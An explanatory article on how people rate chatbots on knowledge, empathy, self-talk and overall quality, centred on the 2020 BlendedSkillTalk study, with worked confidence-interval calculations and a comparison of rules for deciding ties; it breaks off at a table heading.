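# Rating Chatbots on Knowledge, Empathy, Talk About Themselves and Overall Quality: Methods and Statistical Limits

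## How people rate chatbots and what the error bars mean

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually in writing. Some chatbots have a narrow job, such as booking plane tickets, and their makers can count how often users get the right ticket. Open-ended conversation has no comparable result to count, so researchers usually have people talk to the chatbot and answer questions afterwards. Some questions cover a single quality, such as knowledge or empathy, and one normally covers overall quality. The researchers then average the answers, calculate a margin of error for each average, and use the margins to decide which chatbots are ahead and which are too close to rank.

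### One rater's session

In *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, chatted with a chatbot for a few turns. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how knowledgeable it was, how well it understood their feelings, how much it talked about itself, and how much they would like a long conversation with it. Afterwards, they repeated the process with another chatbot. The study is usually called BlendedSkillTalk, after the collection of conversations published with it.

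Each number the rater clicks is a *rating*. Each quality that has its own question, such as knowledge or empathy, is an *axis*. The rater's single summary judgement is the chatbot's *overall quality*. Smith and colleagues measured overall quality by raters' desire for a long conversation, while other researchers ask how good the conversation was.

Suppose the chatbot makes a rater laugh in its second message, and she gives it a 5 for knowledge although it never stated a fact. This is a *halo effect*, in which a general impression affects the scores on every axis.

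A rater can also work without a scale by making a *pairwise comparison*, in which she looks at two conversations with different chatbots and picks the better one. A typical question, from *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Some versions let her answer that neither is better. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that comparing two conversations spares her from having to keep the same idea of a 3 from the first conversation to the last. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) adds two practical worries about ratings. The first chatbot a worker meets can heavily influence the scores she gives all the others, and the pool of workers changes over time, so researchers usually have to collect fresh ratings for old chatbots whenever they test a new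 one. A drawback of comparing whole conversations is that some people have to hold them before others can judge them.

A *first-party* rater rates a conversation she took part in, while a *third-party* rater only reads the transcript. The difference matters most for questions such as empathy, because a first-party rater knows whether she felt understood and a third-party rater has to guess.

*Agreement between raters* is how often two people give the same answer about the same conversation. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". Their answers matched 47.4% of the time, but with these three options they would have matched about 35% of the time by chance. Statisticians therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as kappa and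 alpha, on which 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for these raters was 0.19, which is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Why people do the judging

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers have long wanted a program to do it. The older programs count the words and phrases that a chatbot's reply shares with a reply a human gave at the same point in the conversation. This works tolerably for translation, where good answers resemble one another, but good chat replies need not be alike. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The human declines and asks for something active, while the chatbot accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The chatbot's reply is sensible, but it scores zero on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap.

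Liu and colleagues then checked how such automatic scores correlate with human judgement. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no such relation. On conversations from Twitter, the best automatic score had a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.39. On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no automatic score had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When they split the human judges at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

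The newer option is an AI judge, a large language model (the technology behind today's chatbots) that reads the text and scores it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced the spread of AI judges through 3,334 papers on computer-written text from four conferences. AI judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, and by then human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. AI judges may not simply be replacing human evaluation, because papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too. But only 37% of them compared the judge with the humans. Where papers did compare them, agreement was moderately good on overall quality. It was poor on several separate axes, which is a problem for anyone who wants a score for each axis; typical correlations were near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

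How well an AI judge performs seems to depend heavily on whose judgement it has to reproduce. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of five human experts 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. Those experts were third parties who watched recordings. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested the harder task of predicting users' own satisfaction with a personalised research tool, and four AI judges did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison, but I expect the gap is real, because participants judge a conversation partly on things that a transcript leaves out, while observers rely mostly on what it contains.

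### What researchers asked about in 2020

Researchers who use people as judges still have to decide what to ask them. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) tabulated the methods of 20 papers on open-ended chatbots from roughly the preceding two years. The table is now dated, but it explains why older scores are so hard to compare.

Finch and Choi found 21 differently named axes, 11 of which occurred in only one paper. The nine papers that rated fluency used four different scales: 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The names were a poor guide to what was being rated. One paper used "consistency" to mean correct grammar, while Finch and Choi use it only to mean that a chatbot does not contradict itself. The papers used six names, including relevance, logic and sensibleness, for whether a reply fits what came before it. Sixteen of the papers used third-party raters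 and only two used first-party raters. The third-party raters typically saw one chatbot reply at the end of a conversation between humans, so they could not notice if a chatbot repeated itself or forgot what it had been told.

Finch and Choi compared the axes by definition instead of name and reduced the list to eight: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation on to new topics) and overall quality. They left out two axes about factual knowledge as too specialised. Emotional understanding closely matches the empathy question that Smith and colleagues asked in the same year, and informativeness loosely matches their knowledge question. Nothing on the list corresponds to how much a chatbot talks about itself.

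Finch and Choi also tried out their axes on 100 conversations between members of the public and their own chatbot from the Alexa Prize, a university contest run by Amazon. They picked 20 conversations for each overall score from 1 to 5 that users had given. One of the two authors then rated the same conversations. Kappa between the author and the users was 0.13 on overall quality, and rose only to 0.22 when Finch and Choi reduced the scale to low and high. The author gave three 5s, compared with the users' twenty. With only one expert rater, the comparison cannot show whether the disagreement came from reading the conversations instead of taking part, or from the author's three years of working on such systems.

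Ratings with agreement this low can still be useful for comparing chatbots. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) used the same eight axes and had four groups judge conversations from one collection: the students who had held them, other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. Between groups, alpha rarely passed 0.5. For overall quality, it was 0.23 between the students who had held the conversations and the crowdworkers who had read them. Yet students' and crowdworkers' ratings gave similar results for the gaps between chatbots. A harsh rater and a generous one disagree about every conversation, but if both score both chatbots, much of the disagreement cancels out when the average scores are compared. The developers tended to see larger gaps than the other groups did, but there were only three of them.

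### An interval from ten ratings

The conclusions depend on the average rating, so we need to know how far to trust it. In an invented example, ten crowdworkers talk to the same chatbot and rate its empathy 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 3. The average is 3.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely single ratings scatter around that average. Take each rating's distance from 3, square it, and add up the squares, which gives 12. Divide by 9, one less than the number of ratings, and take the square root:

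standard deviation = √(12 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.155

(The 9 makes up for the fact that the ratings lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one.)

The *standard error* measures something else, namely how far the average itself would typically land from the true average, the one that endless sampling would give. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings:

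standard error = 1.155 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.365

To get a *95% confidence interval*, multiply the standard error by a number from a statistical table, 2.26 for ten ratings, and go that far to each side of the average:

half-width = 2.26 × 0.365 ≈ 0.83

The interval is 3 ± 0.83, or 2.17 to 3.83. With a hundred ratings and the same scatter, the multiplier falls to 1.98, the standard error to 0.115 and the half-width to 0.23. Smith and colleagues report similar half-widths, 0.2 or 0.3, with at least a hundred conversations per chatbot. Halving the interval from there takes about four hundred ratings.

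The 95% is the method's long-run success rate. If a hundred teams each recruited ten new workers from the same pool and calculated an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true average, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this rate describes a long run of intervals and not any single one. It is therefore wrong to conclude that the true average has a 95% chance of lying between 2.17 and 3.83. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that such a statement needs a different, Bayesian calculation with extra assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand.

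The interval also doesn't contain 95% of the ratings. In this example, it contains four of the ten, the 3s. If a second team repeats the study at the same size, its average will fall inside the first team's interval only about 83% of the time, a figure that *On variation and uncertainty* takes from work by Cumming and colleagues. The second average has sampling noise of its own, so the typical gap between the two averages is √2, or about 1.41, standard errors. The interval is too narrow to contain the second average 95% of the time because it accounts for sampling noise in only the first.

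Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statistics teachers. It is also worth checking what a chart's error bars represent, because some extend one standard error to each side. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, such bars give a 68% interval in a large sample but only a 58% interval with three observations.

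### Errors that no interval shows

The calculation above is valid only if the workers are a random sample of the people of interest and their ratings are independent. Ten ratings from one generous worker, for example, would not count as ten pieces of evidence. The interval can also be narrow when the question is bad. If ten thousand people rated whether a chatbot was "friendly and well informed", the interval would be tiny, but nobody could interpret the average because the question combines two qualities.

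What raters hear about a model beforehand can also shift its average rating. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 crowdworkers read a web page about one of six AI models and then did three tasks with it. The page described the model accurately to a third of the workers, as better than it was to another third, and as worse than it was to the rest. On a 7-point scale of perceived intelligence, workers who read the flattering description initially rated the model 5.46 on average, and those who read the unflattering one rated it 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the actual model and showed no clear effect of the description. A confidence interval around either group's average reflects how much the ratings within that group differ, so it doesn't account for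 a shift caused by a description everyone in the group read.

The choice of raters can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed scores that three experts and five crowdworkers had given to the same 1,600 news summaries. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was not clicking at random. But the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.006 to 0.072, depending on the axis. Adding more crowdworkers of the same sort would have narrowed the interval around the crowd's average without bringing it closer to the experts'. The texts were summaries, not conversations, and the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores. Narayanan does not settle which panel was right.

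## Eight chatbots rated on four axes: the BlendedSkillTalk study of 2020

By 2020, researchers had trained separate chatbots to share facts, to respond to feelings and to talk about themselves. Smith and colleagues at Facebook AI Research asked whether one chatbot could do all three in the same conversation. The hard part is choosing the right skill for the moment. For example, a person whose dog has just died wants sympathy rather than facts about dogs. The study compared several ways of combining the skills and had people rate each chatbot on each skill and overall.

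### Three skills and the conversations that teach them

For each skill there was already a large collection of conversations between crowdworkers, from which a chatbot could learn.

The collection for talking about oneself, ConvAI2, is named after the chatbot contest that used it. Each worker received a *persona*, a list of at least five sentences such as "I have four children" and "I recently got a cat" (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). Pairs of workers then got to know each other while playing these characters. The training set has 17,878 conversations.

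The dataset for knowledge is *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). In each conversation, one worker, the "wizard", saw Wikipedia passages before every reply and could base the reply on one of them. The other worker played a curious learner and couldn't see the passages. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

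For empathy, Smith and colleagues used EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 conversations that Rashkin, Smith and colleagues collected for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018). In each conversation, one worker described a time when they had felt a particular emotion from a list of 32, and another responded without knowing which emotion it was.

Smith and colleagues then added a fourth collection, BlendedSkillTalk, with about 5,000 training conversations in which workers tried to show knowledge, show empathy or talk about themselves as the conversation required. To keep workers from relying on one skill, the researchers showed one member of each pair three suggested replies, each from a chatbot trained on a different skill. These workers used a suggestion about a fifth of the time.

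The researchers kept about 1,000 more blended conversations out of the training set to check the chatbots' progress. Other workers labelled every message in 740 of these, and could give each message as many labels as they liked. Knowledge and empathy each received about 20% of the labels. The remaining 59% were for speakers talking about themselves, either their background and interests or things that had happened to them.

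### The eight chatbots

All eight chatbots were *retrieval* systems, which choose each reply from lines that people wrote in the training conversations, based on the conversation so far, instead of composing their own sentences. They all used the same kind of neural network, with 256 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), which the researchers had first trained on Reddit discussions. The names below are from the study; MT stands for multi-task.

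- ConvAI2 learned its skill from the persona conversations only.
- WoW learned from the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations only.
- ED learned from EmpatheticDialogues only.
- BST learned from the blended conversations only.
- Random-Skill gave each turn to ConvAI2, WoW or ED at random.
- MT Two-Stage also used those three chatbots, but a separate program, a classifier, read the conversation and chose which of them should reply.
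- MT Single-Skills was one network trained on all three single-skill collections together.
- MT Single-Skills + BST fine-tuning was that same network after further training on the blended conversations.

The last two had to be corrected before they were rated. Only the ConvAI2 conversations came with personas, so a network could learn to respond to any persona by talking about itself. The blended conversations all have personas, and MT Single-Skills at first took 64% of its replies in them from ConvAI2 and only 11% from Wizard of Wikipedia. Smith and colleagues therefore added a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked them, after which the shares were 39% and 29%.

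These chatbots were small, and later ones have surpassed them. The same laboratory's next chatbot, BlenderBot 1, generated its own replies and had up to 9.4 billion parameters, and BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion, according to ParlAI, the laboratory's software platform for chatbot research. The study's design is still useful because each single-skill chatbot had a known speciality, so we can check whether raters noticed it and whether it raised the chatbot's overall score.

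### Four questions after each conversation

After chatting, a worker answered four questions on scales from 1 to 5:

| Axis | Question | 1 means | 5 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "How knowledgeable was your chat partner" | not at all | very |
| Empathy | "Did the responses of your chat partner show understanding of your feelings" | not at all | very much |
| Personal | "How much did your chat partner talk about themselves" | not at all | a lot |
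| Overall quality | How much the worker would like a long conversation with this partner | not at all | a lot |

The first question is about the partner, the second about the partner's replies, and the last about the rater's own wishes. The Personal question is about an amount, which a rater can report without judging whether it was right.

The empathy question had changed since the earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues, in which raters judged a chatbot's reply to somebody else's story. In the 2020 study, raters chatted with the bot themselves and judged how it responded to their own feelings. They had to choose a number even if the conversation, such as one about football, involved little feeling.

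The researchers collected at least 100 rated conversations per chatbot from 234 crowdworkers. No worker contributed more than ten, which kept a few very active workers from dominating the results. The total of at least 800 conversations works out to an average of 3.4 per worker, so most workers can't have rated all eight chatbots. Part of any difference between two chatbots' average ratings may therefore come from different people having rated them.

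Smith and colleagues discarded all the work of anyone who gave the same ratings in every conversation, wrote messages of fewer than three words, used capitals too often, repeated themselves too much, or wrote something that an automatic safety filter flagged. Workers couldn't write more than 30 words in a message or copy lines from a persona word for word.

Only one of these rules concerns how the workers rated, and the rest concern how they chatted. A worker who chose ratings at random would have passed that rule. So would a worker who gave one chatbot a 4 on all four axes and the next a 2 on all four, an extreme halo effect. The filters removed workers who weren't trying, but they couldn't remove careful workers who saw no difference between the axes.

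### The average ratings

| Chatbot | Overall quality | Personal | Empathy | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| WoW | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| ED | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| BST | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Random-Skill | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| MT Two-Stage | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| MT Single-Skills | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| MT Single-Skills + BST fine-tuning | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

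The study's confidence intervals were ±0.2 or 0.3, but its table omits them to avoid clutter. With intervals that wide, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two chatbots' ratings is weak evidence of a real difference on its own.

The two earlier studies report different statistics with their averages. Rashkin and colleagues, who also had at least 100 ratings per chatbot, give standard errors, as in 3.76 ± 0.11. The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is about twice the standard error. The Wizard of Wikipedia study gives standard deviations, mostly between 1.1 and 1.4. With 100 ratings, a standard deviation of 1.3 gives a half-width of about 0.26. So the ratings varied by similar amounts in all three studies, although the reported figures look very different.

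The four chatbots that learned from more than one skill, or from conversations that blended skills, had higher overall scores (3.3 to 3.6) than the three specialists and Random-Skill (2.6 to 3.0). Smith and colleagues judged MT Two-Stage and the fine-tuned MT Single-Skills to be the best, and noted that the latter has less than a third as many parameters.

### Talking about itself a lot

ConvAI2 scores highest on the Personal axis, at 3.4, but only 3.0 for overall quality, level with ED and behind four other chatbots. Random-Skill matches the study's best chatbot on Personal, at 3.2, but scores 2.7 overall, almost a full point lower.

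A higher Personal score is not necessarily better, and these results look odd only if we assume it is. The question asks how much the chatbot talked about itself, and a speaker can do that too much, whereas we would normally want more *knowledge* and *empathy*. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a standard form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation, has a separate class, called features, for qualities of which more is not generally better. The Personal axis belongs in that class, unlike the knowledge and empathy axes beside it in the table.

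The question seems to have worked as a measure of how much a chatbot talked about itself. ConvAI2, which was trained on conversations where people described themselves, has the highest average, and WoW, which was trained on conversations about encyclopedia articles, has the lowest. To measure quality, Smith and colleagues could have asked whether the chatbot talked about itself too little, too much or about the right amount.

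Smith and colleagues suggest that Random-Skill got these results because talk about personal topics "can always work", while knowledge and empathy have to suit the context. A remark about one's cat is rarely out of place in small talk, but a fact about cats fits only a conversation about cats, and sympathy fits only when someone has a problem. If a chatbot picks its skill at random, its personal remarks will therefore usually fit, but much of its knowledge and empathy will be out of place.

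We can test this idea by comparing MT Two-Stage with Random-Skill in the table, because they drew on the same three chatbots and differed only in that MT Two-Stage used a classifier to choose among them. The classifier's choices raised the overall score from 2.7 to 3.5, empathy from 2.9 to 3.6 and knowledge from 3.2 to 3.7, but raised Personal only from 3.2 to 3.3. We would expect this if knowledge and empathy depend on timing and the amount of talk about oneself mostly does not. We can also infer little about quality from the Personal score, since these two chatbots are nearly equal on it but 0.8 apart overall.

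Random-Skill's three components, ConvAI2, WoW and ED, average 3.3 for knowledge, 3.1 for empathy and 2.9 overall. Random-Skill is 0.1 or 0.2 lower on each of these but higher on Personal, at 3.2 against an average of 3.0. The gaps are small enough to be noise, though they are in the direction that the paper's explanation predicts.

The contest that produced the ConvAI2 collection had already run into a similar problem with the number of questions a chatbot asks. Its human judges scored how much they had enjoyed talking to each chatbot, from 1 to 4. Hugging Face's entry averaged 2.68 and lost to Lost in Conversation, which averaged 3.11. When the organisers had two people reread some of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, a common complaint about Hugging Face's was that it "asked too many questions". In 100 conversations it had begun a reply with a word such as "what"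 or "who" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Asking questions is normally a sign of interest in the other person. If the judges had rated how many questions each chatbot asked, Hugging Face's would presumably have scored highest on that axis despite losing the contest.

The contest also tested something close to the Personal axis. After chatting, each judge saw two personas and had to pick the one the chatbot had been using. Judges were right 93% of the time for the ADAPT Centre's chatbot, nearly as often as for human partners (96%), so it must have told them a good deal about its character. But its enjoyment score, 1.6, was the lowest of the six finalists. The organisers often saw chatbots repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a conversation dull even though it helps judges recognise the persona.

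### How closely each axis follows overall quality

Two striking rows could be exceptions, so it helps to check how each axis correlates with overall quality across all eight chatbots. Smith and colleagues do not report these correlations, but we can calculate them from the paper's rounded averages.

Take Personal as the example. The eight Personal scores average 3.11 and the eight overall scores average 3.14. WoW is 0.41 below the first average and 0.54 below the second, and the product of these distances is 0.222. Working out the same product for the other chatbots (it is negative when a chatbot is above one average and below the other) and adding up all eight gives 0.236. To put the result on the scale from −1 to 1, divide by the square root of the two columns' sums of squared distances, multiplied together:

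correlation = 0.236 ÷ √(0.329 × 0.959) ≈ 0.42

WoW accounts for 0.222 of the 0.236, which means that the other seven chatbots contribute almost nothing. Leaving WoW out and starting again gives the right-hand column:

| Axis | Correlation with overall quality, all eight chatbots | Without WoW |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Knowledge | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Personal | 0.42 | −0.06 |

The moderate correlation for Personal thus comes from one chatbot, WoW, which talked little about itself and was also unpopular. People may have disliked it for another reason, since it also tied with Random-Skill for the lowest empathy score. Leaving out ConvAI2 instead raises the correlation to 0.60. Little can be concluded from a correlation that ranges from −0.06 to 0.60 depending on which chatbot is left out, and even the steadier correlations for empathy and knowledge are based on only eight chatbots.

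A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that how much a chatbot talks about itself is irrelevant. It measures how well a straight line fits, and the best amount may be somewhere in the middle. The table is compatible with that, since the chatbots that talked about themselves most and least both did worse overall than the four best, which scored between 3.0 and 3.3 on Personal. But a moderate amount was clearly not enough for a high overall score, since Random-Skill and ED are also in that middle range and scored 2.7 and 3.0 overall.

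The 0.97 correlation for empathy may mean that people want a long conversation with a chatbot because it understands them, but a halo effect would produce the same figure. The knowledge and empathy ratings also correlate with each other, at 0.92, although the two skills have little in common.

Another possible explanation is that the chatbots with several skills really were better at both knowledge and empathy, since they had learned from encyclopedic and emotional conversations. To separate the explanations, we would need to know whether individual raters gave the same chatbot different marks for knowledge and empathy, but the study reports only averages.

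Rashkin and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a chatbot for empathy alone. Training it on EmpatheticDialogues and drawing its replies from that collection instead of Reddit raised its empathy score from 2.82 to 3.76 and its relevance score from 3.03 to 3.76. Fluency rose only from 4.14 to 4.37, so the raters were not simply giving higher marks for everything. Empathy and relevance may have risen together because they overlap in meaning. When someone has just described a break-in, for example, a sympathetic reply is also a relevant one.

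### The knowledge specialist that did not lead on knowledge

Of the three specialists, ED did best on empathy and ConvAI2 on Personal, as their training would suggest. WoW scored 3.3 on knowledge, between ConvAI2 at 3.2 and ED at 3.4, although it should have done best there. Smith and colleagues describe the three as similar on knowledge.

Part of the reason may be that WoW had less knowledge than its name implies. The human wizards could look things up before replying, but WoW selected its replies from lines that wizards had already written. It could state a fact only if one of those lines contained it, and that line might come from a conversation about something else.

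But lack of facts can't be the whole explanation. MT Two-Stage got its knowledgeable replies from WoW and used it for only some turns, yet it scored 3.7 for knowledge, higher than WoW itself. The scores can't distinguish between two possible explanations. People may give credit for a fact only when it fits the conversation, as the paper's comment on Random-Skill implies, or they may have enjoyed talking to MT Two-Stage more and marked it up on everything.

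Earlier results from the Wizard of Wikipedia study show that displaying knowledge and being good company are different things. Dinan and colleagues had people chat with several chatbots on a chosen topic and rate how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. As a rough measure of the knowledge on display, the researchers calculated how far each speaker's words overlapped with the opening of the topic's Wikipedia article. On topics that had occurred in training, the results were as follows:

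| Speaker | Overlap with Wikipedia | How much people liked the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.1 | 4.13 |
| Retrieval chatbot without access to Wikipedia | 19.8 | 3.33 |
| Retrieval chatbot with access | 23.4 | 3.43 |
| Chatbot writing its own replies, without access | 15.3 | 2.11 |
| Chatbot writing its own replies, with access | 30.0 | 2.92 |

Access to Wikipedia clearly helped the chatbots that wrote their own replies. For the retrieval chatbots, which are closer to the eight in the 2020 study, access increased their replies' overlap with Wikipedia, but the difference in how much people liked them was not statistically significant. People liked human partners best by a wide margin, and humans borrowed the least from Wikipedia.

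One of the published conversations illustrates why quoting more didn't always help. A person says he is looking for a showerhead with better water pressure, and the chatbot soon tells him that the ancient Greeks were the first to have showers. It then adds that the original showers were neither indoors nor man-made. A rater could fairly call this chatbot knowledgeable and still not want a long conversation with it.

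### The automatic score gives a different order

Before asking people to rate the chatbots, Smith and colleagues tested them automatically with a score called *hits@1*. The program cuts off a real conversation between two people at some point and shows the chatbot the reply that came next, mixed in with replies from elsewhere in the collection. Hits@1 is the percentage of times the chatbot ranks the real reply first. The test for ConvAI2 had 20 candidate replies and those for the other two single-skill collections had 100, so guessing would score 5% on ConvAI2 and 1% on the others.

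The researchers ran this test on the new blended conversations and on the three older collections. The table below lists the chatbots in the order that people preferred:

| Chatbot | Overall quality, rated by people | Hits@1 on blended conversations | Average hits@1 on the three older collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Single-Skills + BST fine-tuning | 3.6 | 83.8 | not reported |
| MT Two-Stage | 3.5 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
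| MT Single-Skills | 3.4 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| BST | 3.3 | 79.2 | 71.5 |
| ConvAI2 | 3.0 | 76.8 | 70.1 |
| ED | 3.0 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Random-Skill | 2.7 | 71.2 | 69.0 |
| WoW | 2.6 | 67.5 | 65.6 |

On the blended conversations, human ratings and hits@1 rank the same chatbot first and the same one last. They differ most on MT Two-Stage, which ranks second in the human ratings and fifth on hits@1, five points behind ConvAI2. The correlation between hits@1 and overall quality is 0.74 for all eight chatbots and 0.92 without MT Two-Stage.

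Smith and colleagues suspect that ConvAI2 did well in the automatic test because it had already learned to use personas, which every blended conversation contains. MT Two-Stage was probably at a disadvantage, because its classifier must first predict which skill the next reply calls for, which is hard to predict. In the blended conversations, speakers stayed with the skill the other person had just used only 46% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. If the real person replied with a fact and the classifier chose empathy, MT Two-Stage would most likely miss the real reply. Someone chatting with it live has no real reply to compare and may be satisfied with an empathetic one.

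Surprisingly, the older collections predict people's preferences better than the collection made for testing blended skills. Across the seven chatbots with both scores, overall quality has a correlation of 0.88 with the average on the older tests and 0.63 with the blended test. Among the pairs that people scored differently, the older tests reverse the order of only one, MT Two-Stage and MT Single-Skills, whose overall scores are just 0.1 apart. A chatbot must have all three skills to do well on all three older tests, but each test calls mainly for one skill at a time, which makes the classifier's job easier. With only seven chatbots, the better match could also be luck.

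Hits@1 can differ from human judgments much more than this. In the ConvAI2 contest, Hugging Face's chatbot scored 80.7% and Lost in Conversation's scored 17.1%, yet people preferred Lost in Conversation's. Dinan and colleagues point out in their contest report that hits@1 tests one reply at a time, after a history written by two humans. It therefore can't show whether a chatbot would contradict itself or ask question after question over a whole conversation. The contest also mixed chatbots that select replies with chatbots that write them, and a chatbot can write good replies without being good at ranking other people's. All eight chatbots in the 2020 study selected their replies, which probably helps explain why hits@1 came as close to the human order as it did.

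## Which of the eight chatbots are tied

Many of the gaps between chatbots in the 2020 study are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so we need a rule for deciding which gaps to take seriously. Smith and colleagues' rule was to bold every score within the confidence interval of the best score in each column of their table. If the best chatbot scores 3.6 ± 0.2, every score from 3.4 up is bold, and readers will naturally take those chatbots to be tied for first place.

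This bolding rule is more careful than common practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that AI researchers usually bold the highest score without necessarily testing whether its lead could be luck. But the rule still rates two equally good chatbots as different about three times as often as a standard test does, and even the standard test is too lenient for comparing eight chatbots.

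### Working back to the spread of the ratings

To check any rule we need the standard deviation of the ratings, which the study doesn't report. It does report half-widths of 0.2 or 0.3 and at least 100 conversations per chatbot, so we can run the usual calculation backwards:

standard deviation = half-width × √100 ÷ 1.98

A half-width of exactly 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 1.0, and one of exactly 0.3 gives 1.5. But these half-widths are rounded, and the cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.26. Since both 0.2 and 0.3 occur, the true standard deviations are probably scattered around 1.26. A working value of 1.2, which is also consistent with the Wizard of Wikipedia ratings, gives each chatbot's average a standard error of 0.12 and a half-width of about 0.24.

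### Four rules for calling a tie

Both chatbots' averages contain sampling noise, so the gap between them is noisier than either. For two separate groups of ratings, the standard errors combine like this:

standard error of the gap = √(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.17

The bolding rule requires a gap of 0.24, which is only 1.4 of these standard errors. Two truly equal chatbots will differ by more than that about 17% of the time.

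Under the standard *two-sample test*, two chatbots are tied unless their scores differ by at least 1.96 standard errors of the gap, or 0.33 points. The test wrongly separates equal chatbots 5% of the time, as designed.

Many readers instead check whether the two chatbots' intervals overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared this rule with the standard test. The overlap rule is much stricter, so it misses many real differences. With half-widths of 0.24, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap passes 0.47, and equal chatbots differ by that much about 0.6% of the time. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, corrects the rule for reading charts. Two 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the half-width) before the difference stops being significant at the 5% level.

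The other remedy is to draw shorter intervals. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, had school league tables in mind, where parents compare whichever schools interest them. They proposed choosing the interval length so that the overlap check errs at a chosen average rate. According to slides by Rindskopf and Viechtbauer (2024), each interval should then extend about 1.4 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which makes it an 84% interval. For the eight chatbots that would be ±0.17, and two such intervals would stop overlapping at a gap of 0.33, which is also the threshold for the two-sample test. Rindskopf and Viechtbauer would ideally show both lengths, since the 95% interval is still the right one for judging a single average.

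These rules all compare two chatbots at a time, while *Tukey's method* considers the whole group. If all eight chatbots were equal, their highest and lowest measured averages would be less than 4.29 standard errors apart 95% of the time, according to statistical tables. With a standard error of 0.12, that is 0.51 points. If we separate only chatbots further apart than that, the chance of separating at least one equal pair on an axis is at most 5%.

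The table compares the four rules, assuming a standard error of 0.12 for every average:

| Rule | Gap needed | Separates two equal chatbots | Finds some difference among eight equal chatbots | Detects a true gap of 0.3 between two chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolding rule | 0.24 | 17% | 86% | 65% |
| Two-sample test | 0.33 | 5% | 51% | 42% |
| No overlap of 95% intervals | 0.47 | 0.6% | 10% | 16% |
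| Tukey's method | 0.51 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

If all eight chatbots were equal, the bolding rule would still leave at least one of them out of bold type in 86% of studies. Tukey's method would rarely make that mistake, but it would miss a real gap of 0.3 nine times out of ten. The bolding rule is defensible for a team that wants to drop the weakest candidates with little effort and test the rest again, but it is a poor basis for announcing that one chatbot is better than another.

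### The rules applied to each axis

The next table shows which chatbots are tied with the highest scorer. Each column lists the chatbots that its rule adds to those in the columns to its left, followed by the total number tied, including the highest scorer. "Fine-tuned" stands for MT Single-Skills + BST fine-tuning.

| Axis | Highest score | Bolding rule (0.24) | Two-sample test (0.33) | No overlap (0.47) | Tukey's method (0.51) |
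|---|---|---|---|---|---|
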